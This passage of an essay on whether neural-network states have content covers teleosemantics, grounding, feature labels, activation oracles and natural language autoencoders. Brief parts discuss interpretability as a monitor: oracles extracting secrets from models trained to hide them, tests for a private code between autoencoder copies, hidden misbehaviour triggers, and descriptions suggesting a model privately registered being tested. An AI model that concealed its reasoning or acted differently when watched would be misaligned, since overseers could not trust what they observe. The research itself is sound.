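where η sets the size of the step. Suppose that the unit's firing makes the answer "dog" more probable. For a photograph with the label "dog", more activation lowers the loss, so ∂L/∂a is negative and the step strengthens the response. For a photograph with the label "horse", ∂L/∂a is positive and the step weakens it. The network ends up with this unit because of how it responds to dogs, and in spite of how it responds to horses.

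Nicholas Shea's version of the theory allows functions to come from learning with feedback as well as from evolution. Training is closer to learning with feedback than to natural selection in the usual sense, because no population of networks competes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also counts the training of language models as the right kind of selection process.

Teleosemanticists still disagree about the unit's content. Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the system uses a state, and at what had to be true for that use to succeed in the past. Later layers used the unit to produce the answer "dog", which succeeded when there was a dog, so the content is *dog*. Karen Neander looks at what the state has the function of responding to. In her best-known case, certain cells in a toad's brain represent small, moving, worm-like things rather than food, because the toad can't detect food as such.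 By the same reasoning, the unit would represent something like a rough-coated animal. Firing for a dark photograph of a smooth horse would still be an error, but so would firing for a photograph of a smooth-coated dog. Shea asks which correlation explains the system's success at its task. If the task is sorting animals by species, that is the correlation with dogs, since the texture helped only as long as it correlated with dogs.

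It is less clear that the task is to sort animals. The loss compares the network's answer with a label, not with the animal. If the labellers had called every wolf a dog, training would have strengthened the unit's response to wolves. We could then say that the unit represents dogs or wolves, or that it represents what the labellers call a dog. What the unit represents depends on whether the labels define success or are just somewhat unreliable evidence of it.

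The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. Swampman talks and acts just like the original, but on a strict teleosemantic theory his brain states have no content, because nothing selected them for anything. The same problem arises for networks if a random number generator happens to produce the exact weights of the trained classifier. The theory implies that the unit represents dogs in the trained file but nothing in the random one, although the files are identical, so no probe or intervention could tell them apart.

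Some teleosemanticists accept this. A perfect accidental duplicate of a banknote isn't legal money either, even though it is physically identical to a real one. An ordinary copy of the weights is no problem, since it inherits the original's history, as a child's heart inherits its function. According to Landau and Keren, Shea answers that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he deals with his surroundings and learns from the results. This helps less with a classifier whose weights never change. People might keep using the random file because it sorts animals well, and that could count as a kind of selection, but the content would then come partly from its users.

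### Resemblance between structures

Structural theories assign content without appealing to history. In Paul Churchland's *state-space semantics*, developed in the 1980s, each input puts a layer of the network at a point in activation space, and the content of that point is its position relative to the others. A single unit has little structure because it can only be more or less active, so the theory applies to the whole layer. If the points for dogs lie close together, with wolves nearby and horses further off, the layout mirrors the similarities between species. If a horse seen in poor light produces a point among those for dogs, the network has misrepresented the horse.

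But the layout might equally reflect similarities between coats. A hairless dog would help to decide, because it belongs near other dogs on a map of species but far from most of them on a map of coats. If its point landed near the pigs, that would be evidence that the layout reflects coats.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that a position in a state space has meaning only relative to the space's axes. Two networks can have the same content at a point only if their spaces have the same dimensions. The dimensions of a network's space are its units, and two networks with different numbers of units have no dimensions in common. Matching the units by what they represent would assume what state-space semantics was supposed to explain.

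Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered this in 2000 by comparing distances instead of positions. Researchers give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of points in each, and correlate the two lists of distances. An invented example with two units in one network and three in the other shows how it works:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
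| Wolf | (10, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| Horse | (5, 12) | (1.5, 2, 6) |
| Distance from dog to wolf | 10 | 5 |
| Distance from dog to horse | 13 | 6.5 |
| Distance from wolf to horse | 13 | 6.5 |

The coordinates in A and B can't be compared, but every distance in B is half the corresponding distance in A, so the two sets of distances correlate perfectly. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colours, varying the number of hidden units and the way the colours were encoded, and found that the arrangements were often very similar. Churchland adopted the method as his reply to Fodor and Lepore.

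Researchers now make similar comparisons between much larger models. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that the arrangements inside different models become more alike as the models get bigger and better. They suggested that the models are all approaching the structure of reality, an idea they called the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". According to Landau and Keren, who discuss this hypothesis, Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that larger models also offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger's team controlled for this, much of the reported agreement disappeared, though some local similarity remained.

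Even perfect agreement between two networks would not show what either of them represents. In the table, the horse is equally far from the dog and the wolf, so swapping "dog" and "wolf" changes none of the distances. Large spaces have fewer exact symmetries, but a mapping that preserves structure is still too easy to find. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, review evidence that text-trained models arrange colour words much as standard charts arrange colours. After a few examples, GPT-3 could give roughly the right red, green and blue values for colour words whose values it hadn't been shown. Coelho Mollo and Millière still deny that such a match gives the model's states content on its own. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly concludes that correspondences alone are not enough,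 but argues that if they play the right role in a text-trained model, its states could well be about the world. Deciding which role is right brings back the questions about use and history that the appeal to structure was meant to avoid.

### Inferential role

On inferential-role theories, the content of a state depends on what leads to it and what follows from it. In the two-label network, the unit's firing does almost nothing except raise the score for "dog", so it has hardly any inferential role. Suppose instead that the unit belongs to a model that answers questions about photographs, and that its firing makes the model more likely to answer that the animal barks and less likely to answer that it has hooves. Both conclusions make sense if the animal is a dog, but neither follows from its being either a dog or a horse in poor light, or from a texture in the picture. So the unit's content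 is *dog*, and the model misrepresents the horse in poor light as a dog.

This is a better result than most of the theories give, and it suits language models, which learn a lot about how words relate to one another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Piantadosi and Hill applied a theory of this kind to them, but doubts that it fits. The paper reads the theory as relying on non-linguistic representations of the world that exist before language, which language models don't start with. It allows that they may develop states that track the world during training. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) accepts an inferential theory and gives up the traditional idea that the job of language is to mirror facts.

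A role in a web of inferences doesn't connect the web to anything outside it. If another planet had animals that looked and behaved exactly like dogs but had a separate ancestry, a model trained there could have the same weights as one trained on Earth, with the same connections between "dog" and "barks", and yet be about different animals. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many webs are coherent, and that something outside a web has to explain why it fits our world. They make an exception for logical words. Someone who infers "it is a dog" and "it is asleep" from "it is a dog and it is asleep", and the other way round, may fully understand "and".

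If every connection counts, roles also change too easily. Further training on one new fact about dogs would change what follows from "dog", and perhaps also the content of "dog". A defender can reply that only some connections matter, but must then say which ones.

### The vector grounding problem

A language model that has received only text is a harder case than the dog unit, because no photograph connects it with a dog. In 1990 Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem for older, symbolic AI systems. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up each string of characters and find more strings, but seems unable to learn what any of them stand for. In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 version, a clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts sending convincing replies. It has never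 come across a coconut, and its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the islanders who read them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors in a language model can be about things in the world whatever meaning people give them. Connecting the vector for "dog" to other words, to a stored image or to a database would only connect one representation to another. The argument that some models do better than this, which they published in its final form in 2026, runs roughly as follows:

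1. A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.
2. States in language models carry information about the world, by way of the people who wrote the training text.
3. Training selects some of these states because the information helps the model meet a standard that depends on how the world is.
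4. So some states in language models are about the world, and the outputs they help to produce are too.

The first premise is a form of teleosemantics, so it faces the Swampman objection and the disagreement about fur. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about exactly determinate content misguided if theories of content are scientific explanations. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) rejects the premise more fundamentally. He thinks only organisms, which have concerns of their own, can have this kind of connection with the world.

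On the second premise, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on indirect connections. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others who had some contact with it wrote and talked about it. A language model is one more link in such a chain. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise finds the model's causal links to the world no different in kind from many of ours, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

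The main support for that premise is fine-tuning with human feedback. The model produces several answers to each question, and people rank them by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then use its scores as the reward for training the first model further. This process tends to preserve states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

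But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all believed that a certain mushroom was edible, training would favour calling it edible even if it was poisonous. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs, and that before fine-tuning they represent only which words occur together. The mislabelled wolves raised the same problem. One reply is that rankings match the truth closely enough for the facts to explain why particular states survived. That seems reasonable for mushrooms that many people have eaten, but less so where raters are guessing. Developers can also reward a model automatically, for instance when a program it has written passes its tests, and that reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program.

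Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in limited domains. Othello-GPT's training rewarded it for predicting the next move, and states that tracked the board helped it do so. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could succeed equally well without any such connection to the world. If states that tracked only word patterns would have done as well, tracking dogs would have given a state no advantage in training. Othello-GPT is a favourable case because experiments showed that it uses the states that track the board. It is also favourable because the rules of Othello fix which moves are legal, while ordinary text has no comparable rules.

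Adding pictures to a model's training data doesn't by itself solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions, and see no obvious way that this training could have given its states the function of tracking anything in the world. On this view, a dog unit in CLIP would presumably represent a pattern in images rather than dogs. This is hard to reconcile with what they write about Othello. If training to predict moves can favour states that track a board, then training to match photographs with captions about dogs could favour states that track dogs.

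### Whether the content comes from people

Many people would reject the whole argument because they think any content in a model comes from its users. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on a post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, argues that meaning comes from the humans who write the training text, set the goals and interpret the outputs. A thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and he thinks more complicated causes change nothing in principle. Another commenter adds that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they work, so being selected for success can't be what matters.

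Part of this objection is about understanding, which the argument doesn't claim for language models. On content, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state got its content from whether it has any. A person's thoughts about uranium depend on other people for their origin, but they are still about uranium when nobody is there to interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière also contrast a language model with a photocopier. A photocopied page gets its meaning from its author, but a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before, so there is often no author whose meaning they could simply inherit.

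Producing new sentences isn't enough on its own, because a program that strings words together at random does that too. The better reply is that a language model's states guide what it does next, and that training preserved those states because they did so successfully. This is also true of the industrial controller, which puts it in the same borderline position as the thermostat. People set the standard of success, but that doesn't show that the content exists only in their interpretation. A sheepdog, for example, represents sheep even though breeders decided what it should be good at.

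### Making AI Intelligible

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from a system's output. A bank's neural network, SmartCredit, assesses a loan applicant named Lucie and outputs "high risk". Lucie wants to know whether the output means that she is a high risk, or whether it is just a number that the bank interprets that way.

Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who hold that content depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its history. The standard example is Saul Kripke's account of names. Someone gives a person the name "Aristotle", other people learn the name from that speaker and pass it on, and a speaker today can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. Each speaker intends to use the name as the people they learned it from did. A network may not have intentions of this kind, so Cappelen and Dever propose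 taking theories that work for humans and removing the features specific to humans. Kripke's account then requires only an initial connection to the thing and a process that preserves it. For SmartCredit, training on the records of earlier borrowers could supply the connection.

Suppose SmartCredit has learned to rely almost entirely on postcodes. Someone who examined its weights might conclude that "high risk" means "lives in one of these areas". On Cappelen and Dever's approach, the output can still mean that Lucie is a high risk, just as people referred to gold for centuries while recognising it by its colour. If she lives in one of those areas and always pays her debts, the output is false, and she can complain that it is wrong. If it meant only that she lived there, it would be true, and she could only complain about how the bank used it.

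Under the same approach, the classifier's answer plausibly means *dog*, because training connected that answer with dogs, even if the classifier recognises them by their fur. The approach also implies that researchers can discover from the weights alone how SmartCredit arrives at its output, but would need to look at its training and use to find out what the output means.

That history may not settle what the output is about. If the training records show which borrowers failed to repay, the output is plausibly about risk. If they show which applicants past loan officers turned down, it may be about the officers' decisions, whatever the developers called it. Cappelen and Dever draw on several externalist theories without insisting that one of them is right, and those theories could give different answers in this case.

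Their approach is also easier to apply to outputs than to units inside a network. Developers choose the words "high risk" and connect them with the training records, but nobody does this for a hidden unit, so its content has to come from what training selected it for or from how the rest of the network uses it. The same is true of the features that researchers find in language models. Their contents may not match human concepts, and researchers name them only after training, so the names don't determine what the features represent.

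## Putting internal states into words, and contents that have no human name

Once researchers have named a feature, the label appears in papers and safety reports as if it described the feature's content. Whether it does depends on how researchers arrived at the label and what they tested it against.

### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, and a person or another language model proposes a description of what they share. To test the description, a model that sees only that description predicts how active the feature will be on new passages, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 units in the hidden layers of an older model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each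 label by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Only a little over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more.

An invented example shows how the score works. Two labels compete for one feature, and the test uses five new passages:

| Passage about | Actual activation | Predicted from "the Golden Gate Bridge" | Predicted from "famous landmarks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge, in English | 10 | 10 | 10 |
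| The Golden Gate Bridge, in Japanese | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| The Brooklyn Bridge | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Alcatraz | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| A soup recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with actual activation** | | **0.97** | **0.52** |

The narrower label scores much higher. But "orange suspension bridge" would make the same predictions as "the Golden Gate Bridge" on these passages and also get 0.97. To tell the two labels apart, someone would have to think of including Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge, which is also an orange-red suspension bridge. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged this limit. The test can't distinguish a label that captures what a unit does from one that captures something correlated with it, so a label with a good score may fail on different data.

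Steering tests a label by changing the feature it describes and observing the model's output. If a feature stands for Texas, replacing it with a feature for California should change the model's answers accordingly. Anthropic researchers made this swap in Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025, when they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Šekrst and Geld report that the model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

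The two tests of a feature's label correspond to a disagreement between theories of content. Predicting activations shows what triggers a feature, which is what matters on Neander's view. Steering shows how the rest of the network uses it, which is closer to what matters on Millikan's. A label can pass one test and fail the other, and then it isn't obvious which result should decide the feature's name.

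### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known labelled feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. One feature was strongly active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model started describing itself as the bridge.

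The feature was also weakly active on other bridges and landmarks. These weak activations are errors, or noise too faint to matter, if the right label is "the Golden Gate Bridge". But the feature could also represent resemblance to the Golden Gate Bridge, which would make a weak response to the Brooklyn Bridge correct. The dog unit raised the same problem, but here the feature's varying strength complicates it. The steering result supports the narrower label, since the model talked about one bridge in particular. We can learn little from it about the weak activations, though, because steering set the feature to ten times its maximum, far above the levels the Brooklyn Bridge produces.

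The largest version of the autoencoder had about 34 million entries, and roughly 65 per cent of them did not activate once in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), so there was nothing to base a label on. Those that did activate were usually easier to interpret when they activated most strongly than at the weaker levels that were more common. The published examples are therefore a favourable selection. Another autoencoder trained on the same model might also have divided the activations differently.

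### Models that answer questions about activations

Labelling features one by one is slow, and the result is a short phrase. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a general-purpose version. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers write a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?", put placeholder tokens in front of it, and inject the activations at the placeholders. If h is what the oracle already has at a placeholder and v is the activation from the other model, the oracle continues with

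h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

which adds the direction of v at the same size as h, so that activations from different layers arrive on a common scale.

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about hidden instructions the other model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words that came just before or after the activations. To test whether it could do more than these tasks, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of them played a version of the game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it. The word did not appear in the prompts, so the oracle had to get it from the activations. It named the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models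 that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59 per cent against 52.

These are good tests because the researchers knew the secrets. The oracle got the Taboo word wrong about four times in five, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Anthropic researchers who trained their own oracles in 2026 found that rewording a question could shift scores by ten percentage points in either direction. When asked why a model had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, from June 2026, attributes some of these problems to the training data and proposes using a better set of conversations, along with activations from several layers at once. Every question also suggests an answer, and better data may not remove this difficulty. For example, asking whether a model takes the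 user to be Russian gives the oracle a plausible answer to agree with.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the question altogether. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the text and R the reconstructor, training lowers the average value of

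‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing h̄ gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

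This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and later penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The readable English therefore comes partly from these summaries, which the other model wrote after being told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text.

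Since the two copies train together, they might also have developed a private code inside normal-looking English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions contain many false details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Researchers can easily catch such mistakes by checking the passage, and they found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, while the reconstructions improved. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference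 was too noisy to identify the false claims in a single description.

The researchers also edited descriptions to steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet on "mouse" or a rhyme for it. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made that word more likely. In a second experiment, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit mentioned no particular answer. This result is better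 evidence that the description had captured something the model used. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

### Identifying a state without describing it

In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, someone at a party asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" His glass contains water, so the description is false, but everyone still knows who the speaker means. Šekrst and Geld argue that natural language autoencoders can likewise succeed with false descriptions. A good reconstruction shows that the text contained enough information to recover the activation, but the text can still be wrong about what the activation does.

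*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a true description of an activation gives a better reconstruction than a false one. The true description did better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four claims made false, the true description did better only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Changing one token in a description turned the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation, so the effect of one false claim is easily lost in the existing error.

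The descriptions can still be useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B English essays by speakers of nine native languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. It then replaced each essay with autoencoder descriptions of four to eight activations from that essay. Across this and similar tasks, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the documents for almost all of 32 ways of asking. The verbalizer had evidently put into words information that the activations contained but the model didn't otherwise report. However, a description can reveal a writer's native language and still be wrong about what the model was doing with that information.

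Claims about the model's own processing are the hardest to check, because there is no passage to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They found them in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state distinguishes tests from real use but deny that the experiments show it to be a belief about being tested. A state that responded to artificial-sounding prompts, or to the format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. In the terms used earlier, the experiments are evidence for a vehicle but do not settle its content or the model's attitude. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural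 Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less careful and says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

The uncertainty affects odd descriptions as well as plausible ones. Suppose the verbalizer writes about dogs when the text is a baking recipe. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a mistake by far the most likely explanation but declines to call the description false, because the computation might conceivably involve dogs. Nobody can rule that out without an independent test of what the activation does.

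### What a model is ready to put into words

All these methods put internal states into words, so it matters how much of a network's activity words can express. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in several Claude models by looking for the parts of an activation that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later.

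A small change to the activation at one layer alters the activations at the final layer, from which the model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. In a single prompt it reflects whatever the model happens to be doing there, so the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, dispose the model to say. Each word has its own direction, and about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once in the middle layers. The paper uses the term *J-space* for the part of an activation that can be made up from a small number of these directions.

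When the model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared near the top of the list in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked for 70 per cent of 50 such questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers also split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Yet when the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, exchanging the inside parts of two concepts put the swapped-in concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Exchanging the outside parts did so in only 5 per cent. This smaller effect vanished when the researchers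 kept the J-space fixed, so the outside parts had worked by changing the J-space at a later layer.

The rest of the model's internal state also affects its output. In one experiment, researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one while the model read a passage in Spanish. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of regular width, which requires keeping track of each line's length. No numbers appeared among the top words while it did this, and altering the directions for numbers didn't change where it broke the lines. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and altering their directions changed the answer.

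So the model can represent something and use it without having it ready to report. A person who asked the model what it was doing, or read off the words it was disposed to say, would miss the line count. A natural language autoencoder could also miss things the model represents. It describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which could include states outside the J-space, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allow that a model may be unable to verbalise some information. Their example is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which researchers may be able to detect by other means.

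But states outside the J-space aren't necessarily hard for people to describe. "Forty-six characters" is an ordinary phrase, and most of the sparse autoencoder features that Gurnee and colleagues found outside the J-space concerned syntax and similar bookkeeping. Some states may also be missing from the J-space only because of how the researchers defined it. Each direction belongs to a single token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no direction of its own. A concept with no name would have none either, so the method could not have found one. The study doesn't rule out states that no human expression fits, but it gives no example of one.

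### Alien content

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could have contents that human languages can't express. They had earlier adapted theories of human meaning to machines in *Making AI Intelligible*, but here they consider that machines may be too different from humans for such adaptations to work.

Their simplest case is a missing predicate. Average lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic data, and finds a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a new disease, which would only need a name. But it might cut across existing categories such as disease and violence in a way that no English description matches, however long. Even then, people would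 know they were missing a predicate, because the system sorts cases into those that have the factor and those that don't, which is what predicates do.

The gap is deeper when human language lacks the logical category for a content as well as a word for it. Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that makes maps and can redesign its own methods. It gives up familiar geometry, mixes spatial with political relations, and uses symbols whose significance depends on all the others. The resulting maps might contain nothing that corresponds to a name, a predicate, or a sentence that is true or false, so we couldn't ask which word is missing. They add that a language model's output might have this kind of content even though it has the grammar of English. The content could in principle be a constraint on probabilities, or something else that no English sentence expresses.

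The ordinary features of current models are very different from the strange maps. They are more like candidates for missing predicates, since each is active on some inputs and not on others. An unlabelled feature doesn't necessarily have alien content, because people may not have looked hard enough or may have missed a long description that fits. Showing that its content is alien would require ruling out every such description, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

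### Davidson on conceptual schemes

Donald Davidson thought the idea of untranslatable content made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he attacked the claim, then popular among philosophers of science and anthropologists, that different cultures or periods organise the world with mutually untranslatable concepts.

Davidson identified having a conceptual scheme with having a language. An alien scheme would then be a language that nobody could translate into ours. Defenders of the idea say that such a language organises experience, or fits the facts, in its own way. Davidson replied that organising something means arranging the things in it, as one arranges the clothes in a wardrobe. If the other language arranges the same things we talk about, we have a starting point for translation. Fitting the facts, he argued, just means that the language's sentences are true.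 An alien scheme would therefore be a set of sentences that are mostly true but can't be translated.

Davidson denied that we understand truth well enough to make sense of this. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that an adequate account of truth for a language must imply, for each of its sentences, something like

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the sentence on the left. If that is the best account of truth we have, then calling something "true but untranslatable" rules out the translation we need to understand "true".

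He had a separate argument about partial failures of translation. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a handsome yawl. (The two boats differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands.) Your friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can decide between these explanations only by assuming that you agree about most other things. When we can translate most of what people say, we can always attribute the rest to a difference of opinion or a difference of words, so nothing forces us to say that they have another conceptual scheme.

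Cappelen and Dever reply that even with beliefs and desires to work from, the method may produce no translation. We could recognise that a creature is sorting objects intelligently, yet find that none of our categories matches its groupings. This seems right, but it weakens Davidson's position less than it appears to. To recognise the sorting, we must already understand much about what the creature perceives and wants, which is the shared background he insists on. He could describe the missing category as a word we haven't learned yet.

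Their other reply, which they consider more important, is that the method may not apply to present AI systems. Davidson's interpreter makes sense of speakers by crediting them with beliefs, desires and reasonable behaviour. Present AI systems, in their view, have nothing like desires and at best something analogous to beliefs. If the systems' outputs have contents anyway, then failing to interpret them as one would a person shows only that the method doesn't apply.

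Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why a system without beliefs or desires would have contents at all. Cappelen and Dever raise this problem with a man named Alex, who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, on the grounds that it has quartz crystals in a certain place. When told that nothing about the rock could give it that meaning, Alex answers that meaning works differently for rocks. Cappelen and Dever respond that an account of what gives a state its content has to explain the features of content. For instance, if content is a matter of being true in some situations and false in others, the account has to explain what distinguishes those situations, and the position of the quartz doesn't explain that.

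A network's features can have a stronger claim than the rock to represent something, because Harding's tests apply to them. For the lifespan factor, researchers could check whether an internal state predicts which communities are affected, and whether removing it ruins the system's forecasts. They would need a way to pick out the property, but a list of cases would be enough to start. Davidson's argument doesn't obviously apply here, because it concerns languages, whose sentences are true or false, and a feature is not a sentence. He could accept that the state responds reliably to something in the world and still deny that it amounts to a concept, but a state doesn't have to be a concept to represent something in Harding's sense.

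### Bridging and integration

If translation fails, Cappelen and Dever see two ways to go on. One is *bridging*, which means finding a content of our own that is usefully related to the alien one. The relation is usually similarity, but it can also be overlap, as when a description of a painting conveys only part of what the painting shows.

They also consider cases in which neither relation is available, and take their example from theories of human language. Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain but doesn't state anything. A listener who could deal only in statements might take "ouch" as "I am in pain". The two differ in meaning but do similar jobs, so the substitution lets the listener respond sensibly. Most feature labels are probably bridges of this sort or of the similarity sort. The label "the Golden Gate Bridge" is close enough to what the feature responds to for many purposes, but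 how close a label has to be depends on its use.

The other way is *integration*, in which people acquire the alien content and make it part of their own language. Suppose the AI system that studies lifespans flashes a red light whenever it finds its factor, and people introduce the word "gloobish" for that factor. The word could then get its meaning in two ways. Under *semantic deference*, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", so the system is part of the definition. Under *metasemantic deference*, the system fixes what the word means but isn't part of the meaning, so if the factor is some property P, "gloobish" just means P.

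If developers had instead trained the system so that the light flashed for left-handed people, then left-handed people would have been gloobish under semantic deference, but under metasemantic deference they would not, and the light would have been flashing for something else. "Water" works in the second way, since alcohol would not have been water even if lakes had contained it.

Semantic deference is easy but achieves little. As Cappelen and Dever note, anyone can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the first words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, and know no more about the poem than before. Using a label such as "feature 31,164,353" likewise teaches us nothing about the feature's content. Metasemantic deference would give people the content itself, but it isn't clear that they can defer in this way just by deciding to. Deferring to a person may involve respecting their greater knowledge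 of the subject, and a machine may have no knowledge to respect. Even if people pass meanings to each other through deference, meanings may have to pass from machines to people in some other way.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

A more practical approach to integration is to show people examples until they can handle new cases themselves. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. The researchers wanted to know whether it had concepts that strong players lacked, and whether those players could learn them.

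When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares lines of play. Schut and colleagues took positions in which one line was clearly better than another, and searched for directions in activation space on which the positions along the better line scored higher. They kept only directions that passed two checks:

- **Could another network learn it?** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that were strong examples of the concept, and tested whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions of the same kind.
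- **Was it new to people?** They compared how well they could rebuild the direction from activations on AlphaZero's own games and from activations on human games. If the human games did worse, the concept was probably rare in human play.

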